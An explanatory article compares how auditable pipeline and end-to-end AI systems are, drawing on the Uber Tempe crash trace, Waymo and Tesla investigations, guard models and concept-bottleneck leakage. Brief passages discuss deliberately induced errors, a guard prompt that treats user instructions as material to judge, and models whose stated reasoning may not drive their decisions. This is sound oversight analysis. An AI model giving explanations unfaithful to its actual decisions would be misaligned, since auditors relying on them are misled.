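# Auditing safety decisions in pipelines and end-to-end models

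## Pipelines, end-to-end models and audits

AI systems now make many safety decisions, such as whether a car should brake, a platform should publish a picture, or a chatbot should answer a request. Engineers build these systems in two main ways. A pipeline divides the work among separate stages, each passing a defined output to the next. A monolithic model is a single network that maps raw input to a decision without having to produce readable output in between. Surveys of the field usually describe pipelines as easier to check because auditors can inspect the outputs passed between stages. How far this is true depends on what those outputs contain and who has access to them.

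Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a school gate with the words "See you all on Monday" across it. In a pipeline, a captioning model writes a description that includes the gate and the words. A text classifier then assigns the caption to a category, such as "possible threat", and a fixed rule blocks every upload in that category. An end-to-end model processes the picture and the words together and returns "block". Both systems block the upload, but the pipeline leaves an auditor a caption, a category and a rule to examine, while the end-to-end model leaves only the picture and the decision.

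Suppose the user complains that the picture was a teacher's welcome to new pupils. With the pipeline, an employee of the platform can read the caption and notice that it has the words right but omits the balloons tied to the gate. The end-to-end model produces no caption, but the employee can add or remove balloons and check whether the verdict changes. This test works on both designs but takes more effort than reading a caption.

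The interface is the form in which one stage passes its result to the next. In the upload filter, it is an English sentence. In cars, it has traditionally been a list of objects with their positions and speeds. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical sequence: sensors collect data, a perception module detects and classifies objects, a prediction module forecasts where they will go, a planning module chooses a path, and a control layer turns the path into steering and braking.

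### Training and construction

End-to-end training adjusts every part of a system to reduce the error in its final decision. The system makes a decision on a training example, and a formula scores how far that decision is from the desired one. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the network to compute how a small change in each internal number would change the score. Training shifts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the score.

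The captioner f describes an uploaded image x, and the classifier g uses that description to predict the correct verdict y. Stage-by-stage training makes f(x) resemble captions that people wrote and separately trains g to label captions correctly. End-to-end training adjusts f and g together so that g(f(x)) matches y. This goal does not require f(x) to remain an accurate caption, or even a sentence. In practice, f(x) often stops being a sentence because backpropagation does not pass easily through a choice between words, so designers tend to replace the sentence with a learned vector (a list of numbers whose meaning is determined during training).

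How a system is trained is separate from how it is built, though writers often conflate the two. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) treats the two terms in its title as rival architectures and calls end-to-end learning a black box in which nobody can trace the cause of a bad decision. Dragomir Anguelov, head of AI foundations at the robotaxi company Waymo, argued in a March 2025 interview that "end-to-end" names a training strategy, not an architecture (TWIML AI, *Waymo’s Foundation Model for Autonomous Driving with Dragomir Anguelov*, 2025). Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes him as saying, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." He favoured a few large components and added that the field had no consensus on whether there should be only one.

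Researchers outside Waymo also describe end-to-end systems that contain modules. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, define end-to-end systems as "fully differentiable programs" that turn raw sensor data into a plan or control actions. This definition requires that errors can be propagated back through the system, but it doesn't limit the number of parts. They add that such a system may have modules with their own outputs. UniAD, a research system, combines three major and six minor driving tasks in this way, and *A Survey on Large Language Model-empowered Autonomous Driving* (2024) calls it "modular end-to-end". Waymo itself uses the term inconsistently. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* claims advantages over "pure end-to-end" approaches and, in the next sentence, claims full end-to-end backpropagation for Waymo's own model.

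An auditor who is told that a system is "end-to-end" knows how its developer trained it, but not whether there is a list of detected objects to ask for.

Five designs show how the two properties combine.

| Design | Construction | Training | What passes between the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's 2018 test car | Separate stages | Probably stage by stage | Object classes, tracked positions, predicted paths |
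| Waymo's current system | Three modules | End to end | Objects and learned vectors |
| Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), from version 12 | One network | End to end | No interface; readable outputs on request |
| Caption-then-classify filter | Captioner, classifier, rule | Stage by stage | A caption, then a category |
| Multimodal guard model | One network | End to end on the verdict | No interface; some models write out reasoning |

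Uber's car is the one that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), its system classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then predicted the object's path partly from a goal assigned to that class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane generally got the goal of moving with the traffic. The entry under training is an inference from this design, since such fixed rules do not let errors flow back from planning to perception.

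Waymo's three modules are a sensor fusion encoder, which combines camera, lidar and radar data and picks out objects; a vision-language model for unusual scenes; and a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. A separate onboard validation layer then checks the path. A slide in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) labels the encoder's output "Objects, sensor embeddings". A person can read the objects but not the embeddings, which are learned vectors, so an auditor who sees only the objects may be missing part of what reached the decoder.

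Tesla went further with version 12 of FSD, released in 2024, which by Nebot and Berrio Perez's account replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), said that the network no longer performs explicit perception of vehicles or road boundaries. Engineers can prompt it for objects, traffic lights or a reason in plain language, but only the control actions matter in the car, and "everything else is auxiliary". FSD is therefore monolithic by the definition above, because its decisions do not have to pass through the readable outputs it can produce.

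These descriptions come largely from the companies, which have an interest in how their designs sound. Understanding AI suggests that Tesla and its British rival Wayve may play down their systems' modularity for marketing purposes, and cites a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram.

The caption-then-classify filter is a schematic design, not a named product. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) uses a similar method, in which a text model marks generated captions as safe or unsafe, but to label a dataset rather than screen uploads. It labels the matching images separately, and its scheme allows for an unsafe image with a safe caption. A filter that reads only captions would let such an image through.

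A guard model judges whether the input or output of another AI system breaks a safety policy. Meta's Llama Guard 4 is one example. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes it as a natively multimodal classifier that Meta made by cutting down a general-purpose model and then fine-tuning it to classify content. Other guard models do more than classify. GuardReasoner-VL, which was trained on 123,000 samples containing 631,000 written reasoning steps, gives its reasoning along with its verdict, though the verdict may not depend on that reasoning.

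### Who conducts an audit

Auditing a safety decision means using records, tests or both to examine how a system reached the decision and whether people can rely on the system to decide well in future. There are four kinds of auditor, who differ mostly in what they can access.

The developer's engineer has the raw logs, the model and the means to rerun it. At Waymo, much of the work of finding and fixing poor driving is automatic. A model called the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs, the company generates examples of better driving as training data, and a Simulator tests the result while the Critic verifies the fix. One reason to want an outside auditor is that Waymo builds the Critic, the Simulator and the driving software on the same foundation model, so a blind spot in that model could in principle affect all three.

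A crash investigator starts after the harm has occurred and works with what the developer provides. In the Tempe case, Uber gave the NTSB a dataset covering about 39 minutes of driving on public roads and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor data.

A regulator can demand information without waiting for a crash. In September 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an audit query titled *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). It covers the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification that its Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel or pedals, meets federal standards. The query examines the company's grounds for that claim rather than any single drive. The regulator still depends on the developer to search its own files. In January 2026, Tesla asked for more time to answer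 questions about traffic violations under FSD because its keyword search had returned many unrelated items. According to an NHTSA document (2026), 8,313 records still needed manual review.

The person affected by a safety decision usually has the least evidence about how it was made. In September 2026 a member of the public petitioned NHTSA over Tesla robotaxis that allegedly exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three links to video footage as the evidence. Video can show that a car was speeding, but not whether the system missed the sign, misread it, or detected it and did not slow down. Official records do not always provide the missing information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report that redactions in federal crash records limit what the public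 can learn from them. A user whose picture a platform has blocked is in much the same position, with only the picture and a notice as evidence.

### What an auditor asks

Whoever conducts the audit, four questions come up.

1. What did the system register? An auditor wants to know whether the stop sign or the printed words entered the process at all, and as what. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) the regulator told Tesla it would assess whether FSD can "accurately detect and appropriately respond to" signals, signs and lane markings. Its questions about Tesla's robotaxi, which the news site Electrek reproduced, asked for the system architecture for "perception, planning, actuation". Both requests use the vocabulary of a pipeline. Tesla can prompt its network for the signs it detected, but the reply would be a further output of the network and not a step that the steering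 command had to pass through.

2. Which part failed? The usual case for pipelines rests on this question. In a modular system, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), "one can track down the initial source of error". The faulty part may be a stage, an input or the training data, and it may lie outside the software altogether: the NTSB gave the probable cause of the Tempe crash as the human operator's failure to watch the road.

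3. Has the fault been fixed? Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars could pass stopped school buses with their red lights flashing or stop arms out. It told NHTSA that every affected car had the fix by November 17 of that year. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the regulator has since found that a majority of the incidents it identified happened after that date. In November 2026 it opened a query into 2,895 vehicles, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. The query is not a finding, and the later incidents may have a different cause. But if Waymo's account of the date is right, installing a fix and curing the fault were not the same thing, even for a developer with modules to inspect.

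4. Could someone have caused it on purpose? An uploader controls every pixel of a picture, including any lettering in it, and a stranger can put a sticker on a road sign. The resulting error may look like an ordinary mistake. Guard models face an added difficulty, because the material they judge may itself contain instructions. The prompt in *Omni-UBench* (2026) therefore directs the guard to ignore whatever the user asks for and only assess it.

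### Three fields of application

Self-driving cars have the most complete public record, because investigators examine crashes and companies describe their designs to attract investors and riders. When the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2025, it counted 58 incidents, 14 of which involved a crash or fire. Responsibility is harder to assign in these cases than in those involving driverless taxis, because Tesla classifies FSD as partial automation that requires a fully attentive driver.

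In content moderation, a platform decides which posts to remove, restrict or leave up. A single error rarely injures anyone, but the person affected can often object, and to do so they need to know the reason for the decision. Pictures with text are difficult to moderate, as the school gate example suggests, because neither the gate nor the sentence is alarming alone.

Guard models do similar work at a different point, screening images and text for other AI systems before a chatbot answers or before its answer reaches the user. Those in *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) can judge an image, a user's request or an assistant's response, and return a safety label and a category of harm. The accuracy of guard models varies widely with the material. *SingGuard* (2026) reports results as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses harmful items or flags harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 Vision, an older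 guard model, scored 0.0025 at detecting weapons when given only the image. Hateful memes were the hardest category overall, with no model above 0.87, because a model has to combine the text, the picture and background knowledge about the group the meme attacks.

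## What the record of a decision shows

When a platform blocks the school gate photograph, it can keep the picture, the caption, the category, the version of each model, the time and the verdict. This stored record of a single event is called a trace. An employee can use it to establish what the system registered and when, for example that the caption included "See you all on Monday" and that the classifier put the caption under "possible threat" a moment later.

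An explanation has to cover why one entry in the trace led to the next. Someone who can explain a step can say what the system would have done with a different input. The final step applies a written blocking rule, so reading the rule is enough. The classifier's step is harder to explain because the trace records only the caption that went in and the category that came out. It doesn't show which words made the difference, or whether "See you on Monday" would have passed. Because the classifier is a learned model, someone has to run it again to find out.

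How much a trace explains therefore depends on what connects its entries. The fatal crash in Tempe is a good test case because investigators published both the trace and the rules behind it.

### The Tempe crash, row by row

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Uber's test car, a modified Volvo, was heading north on Mill Avenue when a woman pushing a bicycle started to cross from the car's left, away from any crosswalk. The driving software logged when it detected her, how it labelled her, where it predicted she would go and what it planned to do. Investigators used these logs and a playback supplied by Uber to build the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The version below includes every row but shortens the wording. Each label and prediction applies until another replaces it.

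| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 35.1 | – | – | Car speeds up because the speed limit has risen |
| 5.8 | 44.1 | – | – | Car reaches 44 mph |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | First detection; radar estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | Software treats her as a new object with no history and no known speed |
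| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static | New label, so no history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Label persists, so software has some history to use |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and left lane | History lost at every change |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | New label, so no history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | Label persists |
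| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works; emergency; braking suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |
| 0.7 after | 37 | – | – | Operator brakes |

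Detection came early enough for the car to stop. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was roughly 110 metres away. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking increased to 5 metres per second cubed. Even within those limits, it could have stopped the car in a little over 40 metres.

The car did not brake because its software never predicted that she would cross. The software based its predictions on the goal attached to an object's label and on the object's tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already seen it. The label "other", used for anything unknown, had no goal, so the software predicted that such an object would stay where it was and ignored it unless it was already directly in the car's way. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history.

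Those rules explain the predictions in the middle of the table, all made while she was walking across the road. At 5.2 seconds, when the label changed from "vehicle" to "other", the software lost the radar's estimate of her speed. At 4.2 seconds the label changed back and the software started again with no history. By 3.9 seconds "vehicle" had lasted long enough to provide a short history, and the software used the goal it assigned to vehicles to predict that she would travel up the left lane, alongside the car. The label changed several more times over the next second or so. Under "bicycle", the software again predicted first that she was static and then that she was travelling up the left lane.

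At 1.5 seconds she was partly in the car's lane. The software again classified her as a static "other" and planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked. The software now classified her as a "bicycle" and predicted that her path lay in the car's lane, so it finally registered an emergency, though it still had not correctly predicted where she was going.

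The car had about 22 metres left and would have needed about 27 to stop, even if it had immediately braked at the full 7 metres per second squared. At the fastest build-up the software allowed, the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach that level. When a situation called for more than its limits allowed, Uber's software held back from braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. She had been looking down towards the centre console and looked up about one second before impact. When the delay ended, a crash was still unavoidable within the limits, and the design did not allow full braking only to make a crash less severe. The software sounded an alert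 and planned a gentle slowdown.

A record of the car's speed alone could have misled investigators about why it slowed down. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the car slowed from 44.6 to 43.8 mph, which could look like a response to the pedestrian. In a note to the table, the NTSB attributes the slowing to a right turn at the next intersection. Investigators could tell because the software had also logged its plan for that slowdown, which it made 3.6 seconds before impact.

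Even this trace leaves it unclear whether the final slowdown began before the operator took the wheel, because of a short communication delay. The system also reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, since a fault log records departures from the design and the software had followed its design.

Given the labels, the rules explain the predictions and the missing braking, but they don't explain the labels themselves. According to the NTSB, the system never labelled her a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. That doesn't explain why the classifier labelled her "vehicle" from the lidar data at 4.2 seconds and "other" shortly afterwards, and the table records only the classifier's outputs.

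### Categories as part of the error

People can follow the Tempe table because it uses ordinary words. They can see from "vehicle, other, vehicle, bicycle" that the software could not consistently identify what was in the road. This failure need not have been fatal, because the sensors detected the pedestrian for more than five seconds and, whatever the label, her successive positions formed a line across the street. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and relied on the new label's assumptions instead. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its label changes.

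The categories that let investigators trace the error in Tempe also helped to cause it, because the planner could act only on what the categories and their goals allowed it to predict. This complicates the usual argument for pipelines, which is that a readable interface shows how the system reaches its decisions. A network without such categories might have kept track of the moving shape and braked, or it might have failed in some other way and left no record as readable.

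Investigators could partly check Uber's trace against data from Volvo's own control modules, which were separate from Uber's software and recorded between 8 and 15 seconds each. The modules' figures for the car's motion agreed with Uber's, but Uber was the only source for the labels and predictions. In the video, the woman appears only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who went to the site at the same hour found considerably better visibility than the recording suggests. An auditor who had only the video might have concluded that nobody could have seen her in time.

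### Waymo's pole and the unexplained score

On May 21, 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software and map on 672 vehicles. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
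- The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole lay in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
- Nothing else stood near the pole that the car would have reacted to and avoided.

A good trace of the event could contain the map version, the score, the planned path and the other objects nearby. These partly explain the crash, because they imply that the car would probably have missed the pole if any one of them had been different. They also imply that a low score could go unnoticed for a long time, because the Waymo would have kept clear for another reason wherever the map had a hard edge or a car was parked beside the pole. Crash records cannot show how often perception scored a pole too low, so Waymo would have to search the traces of uneventful drives to find out.

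The list does not explain the low score. The federal form has a field for the cause of the defect, where Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported". It entered the same in several less interesting fields, so this is not necessarily evasion, and Waymo may know far more than it filed. The company also does not define the score, though the name suggests an estimate of how much damage a collision with the object would do.

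If a learned model produces that estimate, which is likely but not stated, even a perfect trace could record the score and the sensor data that went in without showing why the score was low. The model might have been trained on too few examples of poles standing in a roadway, or it might have responded to the light in the alley or to something nobody has thought of. In Tempe, an investigator could read the rule that led from the label to the prediction, but here the corresponding step is a calculation over learned numbers. An explanation such as "the score was low because the pole was thin" would therefore be a hypothesis to test.

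Waymo repaired the system without publishing a cause. It updated the software to improve the car's response to poles and added the missing hard edges to the map. The map update removes the first condition on the list and would protect the car even if the score stayed wrong. Every affected car had both updates by June 6, sixteen days after the collision. The updates may be enough for safety, but an auditor can't tell from the report whether perception now rates poles correctly or the rest of the system now works without a correct rating.

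The recall also shows why a trace should include the map version. One of the four conditions was a gap in the map, so someone who saved the sensor data and the software version but not the map version could not reconstruct this collision.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla for

Uber and Waymo could both report on named stages of their systems, but the American regulator, NHTSA, has since put much the same questions to a company whose network has no required stages. In October 2025, NHTSA opened case PE25012, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), on cars that ran red lights or entered opposing lanes. Some drivers complained that the car's display showed the wrong signal. In at least some of the crashes, the car appeared to stop completely at a red light and then drive into the intersection.

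That behaviour has more than one possible explanation. FSD may have registered the red light and later decided to go anyway. It may have stopped correctly and then misread the signal, or stopped for some other reason and never registered the light. According to *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a summary on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), investigators think the fault probably lay in the decision and not in the cameras. NHTSA's opening document does not draw that conclusion, and the complaints about wrongly displayed signals suggest that in at least some incidents the problem began before the decision. Only a record from inside the system could distinguish between these explanations.

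On December 3, 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for timelines that would look much like the Tempe table. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 reports filed under a federal crash-reporting order and 4 media reports. Tesla was to supply a timeline for every incident with a confirmed or alleged crash, starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. Each timeline should include how FSD perceived and classified signals, signs and lane markings, whether that perception was accurate, and whether it conflicted with the map. It should also include FSD's planned movement and target lane, what the car indicated to the driver, and what the driver did with the wheel and pedals.

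These items call for different kinds of evidence. A log could provide what FSD perceived and planned, if FSD produces that information and the car keeps it. A log of the system's own outputs couldn't establish whether the perception was accurate, so somebody has to compare the output with independent evidence of the signal's colour, such as video. NHTSA asks about causes separately when it requests Tesla's assessment of the "failure mechanism(s)" and contributing factors. It thus distinguishes the trace from the explanation, though its letter doesn't use either word.

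These records may not exist. NHTSA asked for a timeline based on "available incident data" and told Tesla to give a reason wherever it could not answer. Tesla could legitimately reply that the network forms no separate classification of a traffic light, and that answer would be informative. The threat of fines of up to $27,874 a day per violation can compel Tesla to search its files, but Tesla cannot hand over an entry that its software never made.

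Tesla's answers are not public, but the public file shows a series of extensions. The January 2026 version of NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla until February 23 to answer most of the requests. According to the memo, Tesla said it could process about ten incidents a week for the group of requests that includes the timelines, and that it expected to ask for more time. That pace is poor evidence about what the cars log. It might mean that engineers have to assemble each timeline by hand, but it might equally reflect legal review or the ownership and mileage data in the same group. NHTSA's second *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), from March, moved the deadline for material on Tesla's own tests and software changes to April 13. NHTSA and Tesla had also agreed to limit that material to the current supervised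 version of FSD. As of September 2, 2026, according to 新浪网, the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first level of a defect investigation, and NHTSA had ordered no recall.

A related NHTSA investigation into crashes in glare, dust and other conditions that blind cameras gives some evidence of what Tesla can retrieve. When the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) described additional crashes, found in Tesla's responses, in which FSD "lost track of or never detected" a vehicle ahead. The regulator therefore received some record of what FSD detected, or at least Tesla's account of one. But losing track of a car is a different fault from never detecting it, and the summary does not specify which happened in each crash. The evidence may also be out of date. The fatal crash in that case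 took place in November 2023, before Tesla released version 12 and its single network, and a record from the older software is weak evidence of what the newer software keeps.

### What an end-to-end system can record

A car that runs on one network can still store most of what a trace needs: the camera frames, the software and map versions, the commands to the steering and brakes, and the driver's own actions. If the network also outputs objects or a planned path for the display, the car can store those too.

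Some disputes can be settled from the record of the driver's controls alone. In July 2026 the NTSB found that the driver of a Tesla Model 3 that crashed into a house in Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, had overridden the car's driver-assistance system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* calls that system Autopilot, while Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, calls it Full Self-Driving. The pedal record shows who was commanding the acceleration, whichever system it was and whatever any network had perceived, and it would be just as useful in a car with a classical pipeline. It does not show what the software would have done if the driver had not pressed the pedal.

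A recording of the display establishes what information the car gave its driver. That matters in PE25012, where part of the complaint is that drivers had no warning of what the car was about to do. The recording does not show whether the displayed objects influenced the steering.

The most powerful record an end-to-end system can leave is one that lets engineers run the decision again. Such a network usually carries some memory from one moment to the next, so its decision depends on the current input and on that memory. In symbols,

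(d_t, h_t) = F(x_t, h_{t−1}; θ)

where x_t is the sensor input at time t, h is the memory, θ stands for the learned numbers of that software version, and d_t is the decision. Suppose a developer has kept the inputs, the version and the memory at some starting point. Running F forward from there, its engineers can recover every decision and every internal number along the way, including those that the car never stored. This is replay on unchanged input. It turns a small log into a nearly complete one.

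The result is more complete than the Tempe table, which holds only what Uber's engineers had chosen to log, but most of the recovered numbers are unlabeled. An auditor may see that an internal value rose from 0.2 to 0.9 as the light came into view without knowing whether it represents a red signal, a brake lamp or a mixture of both. Replay can regenerate a missing label in a pipeline, but in a monolithic model it regenerates only the calculation, and someone still has to work out what the values represent.

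Replay also depends on details that a casual log leaves out. The stored frames have to match what the network received, and compressed video may not. If the log lacks the network's memory at the starting point, engineers need enough earlier footage to rebuild it. Small differences in how a chip orders its arithmetic can change the last digits of a result and, in a close case, the decision. A simple check is to compare the replayed commands with the ones the car issued. If they agree, engineers can place some trust in the regenerated outputs. If they don't, an input is missing, the version is wrong, or somebody has altered the log.

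Replay is easy to confuse with playback and simulation, and the Tempe file has an example of each. Uber's playback displayed sensor data and vehicle motion from the drive, which people can view without running the driving software. Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking, which Uber's design switched off whenever the automated system was driving, would have performed. Across 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and angle, the Volvo system avoided her in 17 and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. These results show what the missing safeguard might have done, but they don't show how Uber's software reached its decision. Because Volvo assumed perfect sensors, the figure of 17 is probably somewhat high.

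NHTSA has already begun asking for something close to replay. In December 2025 it asked for recordings of the centre display, and in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) it also asked for simulated recreations of it. Engineers can also look for causes by changing the recorded input and rerunning the software, which goes beyond the record of what happened.

### Limits of architecture, logging and access

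An outsider who asks what a car perceived may get no answer for several reasons, only one of which concerns how the developer built the system.

A log cannot record a step that the architecture does not include. If nothing in the network has to represent "red light" before the car brakes, no logging policy can capture that step. Prompting the network for the signal's colour, even in a replay, only produces another output and does not recover a step from the original decision. Learned vectors in a modular system raise a similar difficulty.

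Logging limits an audit when the information existed but nobody kept it, or nobody kept it in a searchable form. Tesla told the regulator, NHTSA, that internal "data and labeling limitations" had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period. Splitting the software into separate stages would not have prevented this, because a company can lose track of which drives ended in a crash with either design. Better storage and labelling would help with both.

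Access is the remaining limit, and the most visible one in the public record. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), from the visibility case, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its marked material secret "in perpetuity". It argued that competitors could use the material to improve their own technology and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. The material includes the data points that Tesla's cars capture. If these stay secret, the public cannot find out which quantities a Tesla stores, and so cannot tell whether missing data was never recorded or is being withheld. The following summer, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that Tesla had claimed confidentiality for an entire response, so no public version existed.

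Timing can restrict access too. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) concerns numerous crash reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes. The car's log may survive such a delay, but footage from a nearby shop or a passing driver may not, and investigators need such evidence to judge whether the car's perception was accurate.

The Tempe record is good partly because Uber's software had stages and partly because Uber gave the logs, the playback and the rules to an agency that published them. Without that cooperation, outsiders would have had only a dark video and the data from Volvo's modules, even with the same pipeline. An end-to-end developer that gave a regulator its inputs, its software and the means to replay them would be easier to audit than a pipeline developer that gave nothing. Current practice falls short of that. *Tesla's driver assist faces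 new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in the United States in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the reports, so readers cannot tell whether the company knows why the cars had stopped.

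## Whether readable intermediate outputs drive the decision

The labels in the Tempe log help explain the crash because Uber's software acted on them. Many newer systems also produce labels, captions or written reasons, but they can make decisions from the input without using these outputs. An auditor needs to establish that such an output affected the decision before relying on it.

Let x be the input, Z the readable output and H the hidden features, which are internal numbers that the system computes from x and that nobody can read directly. The decision d can then take one of two forms:

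d = f(Z)

d = f(Z, H)

If the decision is f(Z), where Z is the readable intermediate outputs, all the input information it uses passes through Z. If the decision is f(Z, H), the hidden features H are a side channel through which information can reach the decision without appearing in Z. Z can then be correct but irrelevant to the decision, because f may depend only on H.

A readable output is faithful if changing it would change the decision accordingly. Faithfulness is different from accuracy. Uber's labels were inaccurate but faithful, whereas an accurate caption of a picture is unfaithful if the filter would have made the same decision with any other caption.

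### The intervention test

To test faithfulness, an auditor runs the system on x and saves Z, H and the decision, then replaces Z with a different value, Z′, keeps everything else fixed, and computes f(Z′, H). If the decision changes as Z′ implies it should, it depended on Z in that case. The test is a replay with one entry altered, so it requires access to the model as well as the log.

Suppose an upload filter uses a caption and a hidden image score. Z is 1 if the caption describes a threat and 0 if it doesn't, H lies between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks the picture when

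0.1Z + 0.9H > 0.5

For a picture with a threatening caption (Z = 1) and H = 0.8, the total is 0.82 and the filter blocks it. Changing Z to 0 lowers the total to 0.72, and the filter still blocks it. The caption therefore didn't decide the outcome, though someone who read "threat" in the caption and "block" in the verdict would naturally assume it did. For a picture with H = 0.5, however, the total is 0.55 with the threatening caption and 0.45 without it, so the caption determines whether the filter blocks the picture. The caption can change this filter's decision only when H is between about 0.44 and 0.56. An auditor who tested only a few pictures could easily choose none in that range, or happen to choose only pictures within it.

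The decision may also change only because the altered Z is unlike those the network was trained on. A careful test therefore includes a control, such as a paraphrase of a caption. Only the effect of changing the caption's meaning, beyond the effect of the paraphrase, counts as evidence of faithfulness.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict version of the definition for models that write out their reasoning before they act. To count as faithful, a model must plan a right turn if someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right" in its reasoning, with "no residual channel" through which the original scene could restore the old plan. The paper distinguishes this from consistency, which only requires the text and the action to match. Every faithful model is consistent by its definition, but a consistent model may compute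 its action some other way and write a matching explanation. The filter above would look consistent on most pictures, because its caption and image score come from the same picture.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

One way to close the side channel is to remove H. Koh and colleagues proposed this in 2020 with the concept bottleneck model, which bases its decision only on named concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes training examples that each have a class label and a list of yes-or-no concept labels. One model predicts the concepts from the input, and another predicts the class from the concepts. A bottleneck for road signs might use "red", "octagonal" and "contains the word STOP". If the first model gets a concept wrong, a person can correct it and see whether the predicted class changes.

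The side channel can come back inside Z because most of these models pass on a score for each concept rather than a yes or no. Suppose the concept is "contains text", and the concept model gives 0.9 to a picture with threatening words and 0.6 to one with a greeting. Both scores round to "yes". But if threatening words usually get higher scores, the classifier can learn to block anything above 0.75. The auditor then sees the same "yes" for both pictures but two different verdicts. The concept score carries information about the decision that the concept's name doesn't cover, which is called leakage.

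A leaky concept can pass a crude intervention test. Setting "contains text" to 0 would change the verdict on the threatening picture, so the decision does depend on Z, but on a part of Z that the auditor cannot interpret. A finer test would change the score from 0.9 to 0.6. The answer would still be "yes", so the verdict should not change.

In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues found leakage in bottlenecks whose two parts had been trained jointly. Mahinpei and colleagues then found it in bottlenecks trained in sequence, where the concept model is finished before the classifier is trained. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* gives an extreme example, in which concepts that are uninformative about the target still allow high accuracy. A concept model trained without the verdicts can still score different kinds of picture differently, and the classifier can learn which scores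 go with which verdict. Training a pipeline's stages separately therefore does not guarantee that the intermediate scores mean what their labels suggest. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 prevents this particular form of leakage but loses some accuracy.

Leakage can also occur between concepts, as when the score for "red" reveals whether the sign is octagonal. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes this from leakage about the task. It also counts it as leakage when a design lets the classifier bypass the concepts.

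Recent work has turned these findings into measurements. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposed scores for both kinds of leakage, and *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses the one for the task. For a true concept c, its predicted score ĉ and a class y, it is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / entropy(y))

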